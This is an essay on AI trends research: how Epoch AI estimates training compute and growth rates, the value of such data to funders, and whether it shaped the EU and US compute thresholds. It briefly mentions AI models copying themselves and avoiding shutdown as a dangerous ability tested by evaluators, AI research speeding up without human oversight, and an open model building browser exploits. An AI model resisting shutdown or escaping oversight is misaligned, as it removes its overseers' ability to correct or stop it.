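# Does AI trends research reduce AI risk? The evidence on its influence, its harms and the value of a career in it

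## What AI trends research is and what makes work high-leverage

AI trends research means collecting data on how AI systems develop over time and projecting those trends into the future. Some of the data cover the computing power, chips, electricity and money that companies put into AI. The rest cover results, mainly the scores of AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Researchers usually publish databases, charts with growth rates, and reports that extend a trend some years ahead. Governments, journalists, investors, AI companies and charitable funders read them, and supporters of the work believe that keeping these readers better informed makes AI safer.

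The best-known producer of AI trends research is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered data on hundreds of machine-learning models. They founded an organisation in 2022, after their paper on the growth of computing power in AI drew wide attention, and it has been independent since 2025. Epoch publishes most of its data for free and also does paid work for companies and governments.

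METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, works closer to the developers. Its best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

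Stanford University's AI Index compiles data on AI into a yearly report, drawing partly on Epoch's work. The Forecasting Research Institute, also a nonprofit, collects probability estimates from subject experts and from "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests. AI companies began to publish their own trend data late in 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a curve showing how his company's models had improved in the initial phase of training, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's.

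### From a training run to a growth rate

Much of the field rests on one quantity, training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often keep the number to themselves, so analysts work it out from whatever else is public. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the method. Where a developer has named its hardware,

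training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another, and large runs typically reach 30 to 50%.

ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020, makes a simple example. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chip, which could mean 250 chips running for ten days. It gave neither the number format, on which the chip's speed depends, nor the utilisation. Epoch assumed the 16-bit format, at which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%:

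2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35 × 10²², two-thirds higher. That is a tolerable error for a quantity that varies across models by factors of millions. Epoch labels an estimate "Confident" when it is 90% sure the true value lies within a factor of three, and guessing the utilisation does not by itself rule out that label.

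Epoch prefers to avoid the guess by counting the operations directly, which is possible if a developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. For the transformer models behind today's chatbots, the count is 6 × parameters × training tokens × the number of passes over the data. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are fragments of text. The six arises because processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes four more. A layer-by-layer count for the original Transformer, a translation model from 2017, comes to about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch puts the largest publicly known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some seventy million times more.

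Many companies publish neither kind of detail. For their models, Epoch can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds where the other model's scores fall on that curve. Epoch tested this by hiding known values one at a time. The estimates missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch does not use the technique for "reasoning" models, which do much extra computation while answering and so may score well without a larger training run. Its entry for GPT-4 depends on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. Epoch's documentation gives that entry as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of about 31 in either direction.

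The estimate then goes into a database. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes one that is updated daily and that anyone can download. The database has since grown to more than 3,700 models. Analysts flag a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

To estimate a growth rate, researchers plot frontier models by release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and fit a line to them. A slope of 0.7 powers of ten per year means growth by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, each year. In one such analysis, Epoch AI used 63 frontier models from 2018 onwards. To gauge the uncertainty, it refitted the line to 500 random samples of those models, drawn with replacement. The median estimate was growth of 4.17× a year, and 80% of the estimates fell between 3.74× and 4.62×.

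That range covers only the uncertainty from which models happen to be on the list, not errors that many entries share. Even so, a growth rate is more reliable than the estimates behind it. If Epoch had set utilisation too low by the same factor for every model, the whole line would be too low on the chart, but its slope would be the same. Errors that change over time would distort the slope. The leading companies have become more secretive, which could produce such errors if the guesses about recent models are all too high or all too low.

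The simplest way to project training compute is to extend the past trend. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fivefold annual growth gives 2.5 × 10²⁷ after one year and 1.25 × 10²⁸ after two. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a more careful method. It projected spending on the largest training run, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run, and multiplied the three. It then estimated the compute of each year's other models from the proportions seen since 2010. Continuing the trends gave about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A cautious scenario gave 61 by 2030 and an aggressive one 528. Early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios implied an implausible demand for electricity in 2030, so the analysts lowered the investment figures. Even a projection that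 looks like a simple trend line on a chart can involve a good deal of judgment.

### What the trends look like in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its update of November 5, 2026, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Growth | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training frontier language models | 5× a year | 2020 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | 2023 |
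| Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score over many benchmarks | 14 points a year | September 2024 |

The rates can serve as checks on each other. Epoch also finds that training costs rise 3.5× a year. Growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar should equal growth in compute, and 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2, close to the measured five. But if the largest runs grow fivefold each year and chip sales only 2.5-fold, the compute used by the largest run doubles each year relative to the supply of new chips. Longer training runs close part of that gap. The rest has to come from companies giving a larger share of their chips to a single model, which cannot continue indefinitely.

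If anything, models' scores have been above the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the capabilities index, higher than they would have expected from the earlier trend for reasoning models. They cautioned that this was a single data point.

Compute and ability are separate trends, though. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, and credited fast progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov had previously estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the work of about 50,000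 Nvidia H100 chips. He then lowered his guess to about 25,000 chips. Errors of that size are ordinary when a company publishes little, but they are large enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal compute threshold.

The choice of measure can also affect whether AI progress appears to be accelerating. Kaplan's and Pachocki's curves show pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index. METR estimated that loss at OpenAI had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, with no matching jump in measured abilities. Researchers do not agree on why. A claim that AI progress is accelerating is therefore not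 very informative unless it specifies the quantity being measured.

### Measuring trends and asking people

Trends research differs from judgmental forecasting, in which a researcher asks people for probabilities or dates and combines their answers. A trends analyst measures something and fits a line, and anyone with the same data and assumptions can reproduce the result. The result of a forecasting survey depends on who answered, what they knew and how the researcher worded the question. Epoch mostly does trends research, and the Forecasting Research Institute mostly does judgmental forecasting.

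People often apply arguments about timelines, the estimates of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, to measurements of AI trends, and vice versa. If experts disagree by decades over when AI will match human workers, that is a reason to distrust any single expert's date, but it has no bearing on whether training compute has grown fivefold a year. Similarly, an analyst with an excellent record on chip sales may have no special authority on timelines, because estimating abilities from chips, and dates from abilities, takes assumptions that can't be drawn from sales data.

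People mix measurement, extrapolation and opinion, which is partly why the three are still confused. For its 2025 projection of model counts, Epoch also asked 13 of its own staff to forecast investment in the largest training run and the number of models close behind it, then chose trajectories that roughly matched their average answers. The agreement is weak confirmation, since the staff had been studying the same trends. Forecasters often start from a published trend line and adjust it. When someone praises or dismisses "AI forecasting", it helps to ask which of the three they mean.

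### Risk and leverage

AI risk, broadly defined, includes three kinds of harm. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop them. Misuse means that people use AI for harmful ends, such as cyberattacks or making weapons. Concentration of power means that AI lets a few companies, governments or individuals escape the checks that others place on them. Trend data can bear on all three. METR's work on how much AI speeds up AI research concerns loss of control, because Kaplan and others worry about AI improving itself without human oversight. Epoch's tests in the autumn of 2026 concern misuse. In those tests, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Epoch's ownership data concern concentration of power, and show that five companies held around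 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Supporters hope AI trends research will help regulators set better compute thresholds, the levels of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. They also hope it will give planners more accurate timelines and help funders and researchers better decide which risks, projects or policies should get money and people first. Critics worry that the charts feed investor hype, that the work helps more capable AI arrive sooner, and that it informs few important decisions.

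Leverage is the effect on a goal per unit of work or money, compared with other uses of the same work or money. The debate over whether trends research lowers AI risk mixes three questions that need separate answers. Does the data change any law, grant or plan? Do those changes lower AI risk? Would the same analyst lower risk more by testing models, drafting laws or doing technical safety research?

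Evidence on one of these questions is often poor evidence on another. A citation count is some evidence of reach but weaker evidence of effect, since an official can cite a figure after making up their mind. If an investor buys shares because of a chart, the chart had an effect, but that effect may not have been good. The producers' intentions can't settle the matter either. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that his staff were split on whether advancing AI would benefit society and that the organisation was neutral on the question. Its stated aim is public understanding, and lower risk would be a consequence.

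The research can accelerate AI development only if readers act on its data, which conflicts with the complaint that it informs few decisions. Both worries can be true only if the readers differ, for instance if investors and AI companies act on the charts while regulators and safety funders mostly do not. Even if regulators and funders did act on the data, and acted well, an analyst with a rare talent for testing models might still reduce risk more by doing that and leaving the database to someone else.

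## When better data changes a decision, in theory

Supporters of AI trends research tend to assume that better data leads to better decisions. Decision theorists have a way to check this, which Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa popularised in the 1960s. They compare the result a person can expect when choosing with a piece of information against the result the same person can expect when choosing without it. The difference is the value of the information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it, for any signal, as the most that the signal can cut a decision-maker's expected loss compared with the best single action open to someone who never sees it. In symbols,

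value of information = Σ (probability of each finding × best expected result given that finding) − best expected result without the data

If the same action is best whatever the data shows, the data has no practical value, however accurate or surprising it is. Data has practical value only if it might lead some decision-maker to take a better action than they otherwise would.

### A funder with two plans

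Suppose a charitable funder has to choose between a plan suited to short timelines and one suited to long timelines. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives examples of both. It treats full automation of AI research by the end of 2027 as a short timeline and by 2045 as a long one. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if timelines are short. Outreach to high-school students and backing candidates for state office who may later rise to more influential posts are worth more if timelines are long.

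Say that a plan matched to the true timeline yields 10 units of whatever the funder cares about, and a mismatched plan yields 4. An analyst offers a report on which timeline to expect, and the analyst's reports are right 70% of the time. If the funder thinks short and long timelines equally likely, either plan has the same expected result without the report:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

With the report, the funder picks whichever plan the analyst's conclusion favours, and gets

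0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

The report is worth 1.2. A perfect report would be worth 3.

Now suppose the funder starts out 80% sure that timelines are short. The short-timelines plan already yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. In 100 such situations, timelines would be short in 80, and the analyst would wrongly report long ones in 24 of those. Timelines would be long in the other 20, and the analyst would correctly report this in 14. So 24 of the 38 reports of long timelines would be mistaken, and after hearing one the funder should still think short timelines about 63% likely. The short-timelines plan would remain the better bet, at 7.8 against 6.2. A report of short timelines would only make the funder surer of the same plan, so the analyst's report is worth nothing here, whichever way it comes out.

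With these payoffs, a report's value is 6 × (its accuracy − the funder's confidence in the likelier timeline), or zero if that is negative. The 6 is the gap between a matched and a mismatched plan. A report that is right 70% of the time can therefore help only a funder whose probability for short timelines lies between 30% and 70%. Changing the example a little shows what else matters:

| Funder's position | Data | Result without data | Result with data | Value |
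|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sure of short timelines | One report, right 70% of the time | 7.0 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 80% sure | One report, right 70% of the time | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 80% sure | One report, right 90% of the time | 8.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 80% sure | Two independent reports, each right 70% of the time | 8.8 | 8.96 | 0.16 |
| 50% sure, with a third plan that yields 8 on any timeline | One report, right 70% of the time | 8.0 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

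In the row with two reports, the funder's probability of short timelines falls to 42% if both analysts report long ones, so the funder should switch. A report that wouldn't change the decision by itself can therefore be useful when combined with a second. This works only if the reports are independent, which they aren't if both analysts start from the same public database.

The last row matters more in practice. Forethought notes that many strategies are good on a range of timelines, since research aimed at short timelines also builds a community that can turn to other problems later. If the third plan yielded 8.5 instead of 8, the report would again be worth nothing. A funder has less need to know about timelines when the all-purpose plan is better.

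The better plan can also depend on how much is at stake under each timeline. Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by 2027, assuming that humans keep control in both cases. If both plans therefore yield 50% more when timelines are long, the funder should switch once the probability of short timelines falls below 60%, instead of 50%. The report that lowered the probability to 63% would not quite justify switching, but one that was right 73% of the time would.

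### What the decision-maker has to be like

Better data can change a decision only if the decision is still open and depends on the data. It won't affect a funder who has already signed five-year grants or would sign the same ones anyway. *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that most people in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, would make the same choices anyway. By its estimate, they would need about 18 months to turn their current best idea into something deployed. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, is further away than that, it argues that they should work on better understanding, and that it makes little difference whether they have 10 years or 100. For decisions about training new researchers, it puts the cut-off at around five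 years.

Commenters offered counterexamples. Daniel Paleka pointed out that if AGI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones, so methods for looking inside today's models are more worthwhile. johnswentworth accepted that the kind of system matters, but thought people should study that directly instead of estimating when AGI will arrive. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought it probably unwise to start a research career that will produce nothing for five years if AGI is less than ten years away.

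The argument's implications have also changed since 2022. At that time, as johnswentworth observed, most people who estimated timelines were very confident that AGI would not take off within 18 months. Forethought's short scenario is now little more than a year away, so by the original rule its probability has become one of the few timeline figures that should affect a researcher's plans, though the difference between 2045 and 2080 still should not.

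Different decisions change at different probabilities. The forum comment *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* approved of research that persuaded people to give AGI at least a 10% chance, but put much less weight on whether the chance by 2050 was one-third or two-thirds. That is reasonable if the decision is whether to work on AI risk at all. But the funder with two plans would choose one plan at one-third and the other at two-thirds.

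The reader also has to trust the source by about the right amount. A funder who thinks the analyst's reports are no better than chance will ignore them and lose the 1.2. Too much trust also does harm. If the funder who is 80% sure of short timelines believes the reports are right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, they will follow the reports and average 8.2 instead of 8.8. This is a good reason for analysts to publish error ranges, as Epoch does when it labels an estimate "Speculative". Trust is hard to win even with a good record. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone decision-makers pay to think about the future, notes that a forecaster's past average means little to a person facing a single high-stakes choice, and that powerful people may find score-keeping threatening. Downing Street set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it.

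Better data also has to arrive in time to change a decision. Leicht (2025), in *Powerless Predictions*, argued that advocates can change AI policy mostly in brief windows, such as the period after the first major misuse or the first visible wave of job losses, and that these close too fast for anyone who starts preparing when they open. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which ran a competition for forecast-based policy advice, described the typical reader in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* as an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Nobody can estimate the training compute of several hundred models in 48 hours, which favours a standing database over a commissioned study. But a database rarely answers the official's exact question, so somebody has to translate the data for them. Leicht thinks almost nobody does, and wants each policy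 organisation to stake its work on one narrow prediction. In the funder's terms, such a bet widens the gap between a matched and a mismatched plan, so good data becomes worth more to the organisation and a wrong prediction does it more harm.

### Knowing which number matters

The analyst has to measure something on which a decision depends. Intelligence analysts faced this problem during the Cold War. In *A Value for Information*, a paper the CIA later released, Oldham asked whether the United States would gain more from knowing the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or the exact number of interceptors that could shoot down American ones. The answer determined which intelligence systems to buy.

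The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure the same thing for AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of that risk. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response. Its answer would remove about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.13% for a question about restrictions on computing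 power. The exact ninefold ratio deserves little weight, because there were only eight forecasters and they spent at most a minute on each answer, but it suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a companion study less favourable to trends research, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks looking for near-term events that would bring their views together. The median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the best indicators they found for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap. They also looked for strong cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. Whether METR or a similar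 group would find dangerous abilities in an AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, looked like a strong crux, but progress in many AI abilities, which trend charts usually track, did not.

AI models are not yet much help in choosing the questions. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight models propose subquestions for 293 forecasting questions from the betting site Polymarket, then measured how far the market price moved when each subquestion was answered. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Models' scores in the study closely tracked their general ability, and stronger models have come out since.

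These studies measure changes in belief, not changes in decisions. Dai and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. By that measure, the report that was worthless to the funder who was 80% sure removes about 11% of the funder's uncertainty, more than the best question in the interview study did on a roughly similar scale, but it doesn't change the funder's decision. Under a threshold law, whether a model took slightly more or slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train may be of little use for predicting extinction and still determine which duties its developer has.

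### Many users and no buyer

This section has so far considered a single user, but a free database has thousands, and the case for funding one depends on their combined gains. Suppose that a database costs $500,000 a year to run and that 10,000 people use it, each gaining $100 from better decisions. The total gain is $1 million, twice the cost, yet no user would pay more than $100 towards it. Subscriptions would recover some of the cost, but they would turn away people who can't tell beforehand whether the data will matter to them, and anyone can copy a growth rate once it is published. Economists call this kind of product a public good. Markets supply too little of it, so charities or governments usually have to pay.

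Nobody at Epoch can know which readers are 50% sure of something and which are 80% sure, but in a large enough audience, some will be near a tipping point. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, wanted AI data gathered systematically in the style of Our World in Data, a free statistics website. This would include the price of computing, the size of models and the number of organisations that had trained a model close to the largest. Each of those series could inform many forecasts that its compilers never thought of.

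But the total value to users can be smaller than it looks. Ten thousand readers add nothing to it if each would have done the same thing anyway. If everyone relies on one database, an error in it misleads all of them at once, and they can't correct one another. The total also includes investors' gains, which may do nothing to reduce AI risk. A public good deserves a subsidy for the benefits its funder cares about. If the funder cares about AI safety, those benefits may come from a few dozen of the 10,000 users.

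### The objections

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities on three claims about AGI. An essay written in response on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, objected mainly that forecasting targets no particular solution, so someone could predict everything about AGI perfectly without making it safer. The essay cited Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which says that speeding up one part of a system helps only in proportion to how much the system uses that part. It also argued that people working on a solution learn about the probabilities along the way, while forecasting teaches them little about solutions, and that returns probably diminish faster for forecasting than for work on solutions.

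This challenges the assumption that the decision is open. The essay's author later conceded in the comments that forecasting is wasteful if a person's estimates already favour direct work and new evidence is unlikely to change that. The funder who is 80% sure is in that position. The Future Fund may not have been, and one commenter thought that a high enough probability of catastrophe could lead it to spend almost exclusively on AI. Amdahl's law is also a weaker analogy than it seems, because a forecast that redirects a budget affects all the work the budget pays for, not just the share spent on forecasting.

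The point about falling returns is the more serious one, although the author admitted having no theoretical model for it. It fits a fixed question, such as whether AGI this century is plausible at all, better than it fits trend data, because last year's figure for the largest training run goes out of date however thoroughly it was studied. The second piece of evidence is also sometimes worth more than the first, as the pair of reports showed. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* raised the objection again in 2026, this time in a dispute over grants.

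Vagueness reduces a report's value in a different way, because the forecast may not be about the thing the funder cares about. Sempere cites a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, who knew of at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI". A forecast for one of them may be little use to a funder who has another in mind. Suppose the analyst is right 70% of the time under the analyst's own definition, and that definition gives the same answer as the funder's 80% of the time. If the analyst's errors are unrelated to the mismatches between definitions, the report is right about the funder's question only 62% of the time, and its value to the undecided funder falls from 1.2 to 0.72.

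This problem is smaller for measured quantities, but it still exists. Sempere notes that a FLOP count depends on the number format and on whether a combined multiply-and-add counts as one operation or two. Performance per dollar becomes unclear when a chipmaker invests in a start-up that spends the money on its chips. Conventions can settle most of these questions. For fuzzier ideas, Sempere suggests combining several overlapping measures into an index, which takes more work and still leaves a term like "disempowering humanity" vague.

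Sempere's other hurdles mostly concern judgmental forecasting. Forecasters who do well on short-term questions learn to predict little change, which may work badly over decades. Forecasting platforms ask questions unconnected to any pending decision, such as how many papers on language processing will appear online by 2030. The questions people most want answered, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve too late for the answer to be useful. Trend data avoids some of these problems, because next year's chip sales will be known next year, but a projection to 2035 does not.

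One of the hurdles applies to both kinds of work. The value-of-information formula needs a list of possible situations, and the real one may not be on it. Sempere gives the example of large language models, whose rise almost nobody foresaw or prepared for, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. A funder who uses the formula to weigh short timelines against long ones can't learn from it that the future will fit neither.

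The funder's calculation still holds under the objection about reckless actors, but it leaves out the harm others might do with the same information. Information cannot lower the expected result of one decision-maker who judges its reliability correctly, since that person can always ignore it. That guarantee does not hold when several decision-makers want different things. If a report gives a careful funder 1.2 units of benefit and helps a careless company do 2 units of harm, publishing it leaves the world 0.8 units worse off. Sempere reproduces a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Eliezer Yudkowsky, long one of the most outspoken people warning about AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it. In the discussion of johnswentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis warned that evidence about which design will reach AGI first is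 also straightforward advice on how to improve that design.

Supporters can use the same formula to reply that a company gains nothing when an analyst publishes a number it already knows. The leading developers know their own training compute, costs and test scores far better than Epoch does, so publication mostly informs outsiders, including regulators and journalists. This reply is weaker for investors and for companies trying to catch up, who are outsiders too. It also works better for a tally of the computing power used to train past models than for a finding about which methods gave the most ability per FLOP. Some critics go further and claim that trend data has already fuelled a race between developers, which can only be settled by evidence.

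## Whether trend data shaped compute thresholds, according to laws and official documents

If AI trends research has changed a government decision, it was most likely the choice of a compute threshold, because setting one requires some idea of how much compute the leading models take. Some websites even say that the European Union adopted Epoch's threshold. Such claims can be checked against laws and official documents.

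### What a citation can show

To find out whether trend data shaped a threshold, a researcher first establishes when officials chose it and what data they could have read by then. The researcher then looks for a document from that time in which officials use the data to choose between options. The best evidence is a threshold that changes from one draft to the next, with an explanation that cites the data.

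A citation alone is much weaker evidence, because the writer may have used the source only for a side point or found it after the decision. The data also made no difference if the official would have chosen the same number without it.

A missing citation doesn't prove much either, because laws rarely have footnotes and a negotiator can take a number from an adviser whose notes never become public.

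### Where the EU's 10²⁵ came from

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to European Commission guidance, the developer may contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

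The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, cites a 2024 Epoch article for the estimate that training a model at this threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The cost has no legal effect, since a developer's duties depend on the FLOP count. The Commission says it set the threshold there to capture the most advanced models.

The article also can't be the source of the number, because it was published in 2024. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, dates the threshold to 2023, and the Council and the European Parliament, which make EU law together, reached their final agreement on the Act in December of that year.

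Earlier work by Epoch might have shaped the Act's compute threshold. Its paper on the growth of training compute came out in 2022, and by the end of 2023 its database covered more than 800 systems. The data could have reached the negotiators through the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which had been advising on the Act since 2020. Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* describes consultations and collaborations with the centre that year.

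Yet Epoch did not claim in that report to have proposed or set any threshold. It had good reason to mention such a success, because it was looking for new funders and opened the report by claiming a direct impact on government policies, citing a British government paper that discussed its work. The omission isn't conclusive, since the Act's negotiators finished only in the last weeks of the year.

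A later study also suggests that Epoch did not supply the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote with three co-authors for the Joint Research Centre, says the EU had "likely" chosen 10²⁵ to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. The word "likely" suggests that they were inferring the EU's motive, and Sevilla would presumably have known if Epoch had supplied the number. However, an official study is an odd place to take credit for it.

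The 10²⁵ threshold fits Epoch's data. Four models in its database had passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2023, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10²⁵. Developers mostly did not publish such figures, so the negotiators or their advisers probably relied on outside estimates, and Epoch's were the best known. But 10²⁵ is also the round number just below the compute used to train the largest models at the time, so anyone with a rough idea of that compute could have picked it without a database of 800 systems.

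Nothing in these documents supports the claim that the EU adopted Epoch's threshold. Epoch's estimates plausibly helped negotiators see how much training compute the leading models used, but this is unproven. A draft or adviser's memo from 2023 that used Epoch's figures to compare 10²⁵ with another possible threshold would be much better evidence of influence than the Commission's citation.

### The American 10²⁶

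President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, requiring companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU and the US chose their thresholds within weeks of each other, with the same public data available to both. The EU's threshold already covered several models, while the US threshold was above every model in Epoch's database and still was at the end of 2024. Officials could use trend data to estimate how many models each threshold would cover, but whether to regulate the current leading models or wait for the next generation was a policy choice, and the two governments chose differently.

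In the American case, Epoch's documented contribution came after the executive order had set its compute threshold. Epoch checked which biological models the order covered. It found one protein model above the threshold, and found the order ambiguous about models that mixed biological data with other kinds. Such work can help officials and developers apply a rule.

In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* how much runs at the two thresholds would cost. Clark assumed Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation, or 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, rented for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the estimates to $104 million for 10²⁶ FLOP and $10.4 million for 10²⁵.

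Clark reasoned that few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but many had spent $10 million, and so predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. The cost of crossing a fixed threshold also keeps falling. Epoch has measured chip performance per dollar improving by a factor of 1.49 a year. At that rate, a run that cost $10.4 million in early 2024 would cost about $3.5 million by late 2026.

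### How many models a fixed threshold will catch

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold by the end of each year to 2028. They reasoned that the total supply of computing power limits how many large models companies can train, so they projected that supply first and then divided it among models of different sizes.

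For the total they had two sources that disagreed. Epoch's list of notable models implied that training compute had grown 6.3× a year between 2017 and 2023. An analysis that a researcher named Dean published in 2024 expected AI computing to grow 3.4× a year, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips that go to AI. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight:

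0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1× a year

They called this weighting subjective and varied the growth rate at random around it. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models for customers, research experiments and other uses.

They split the training compute between models using a pattern in Epoch's data. Each year, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of all training compute, models between ten and a hundred times smaller than the largest used about 9%, and so on. In 2023, for example, the models on the list used 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, of which those trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used about 1.2 × 10²⁶.

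The size of the largest model was the hardest to estimate. Kumar and Manning let its share of a year's training compute range from roughly 5% to 50%, with a midpoint of about 16%. A low share means many developers can train models of nearly the same size, which raises the count. Their program then drew models at random from each size band until it had used up the band's compute, and counted those above each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the median count and, in brackets, the range covering the middle 90% of runs.

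| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In the median forecast, 22 new models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so the EU's list would grow faster every year. It would also include many relatively small models. By the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning expect about 27 models above 10²⁷ FLOP, each using at least 100 times as much compute as a model that just crosses the EU's threshold. They suggest that governments either hire more staff and reduce the duties on less risky models, or exclude some models.

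By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest model so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. The range is wide, from 6 to 35.

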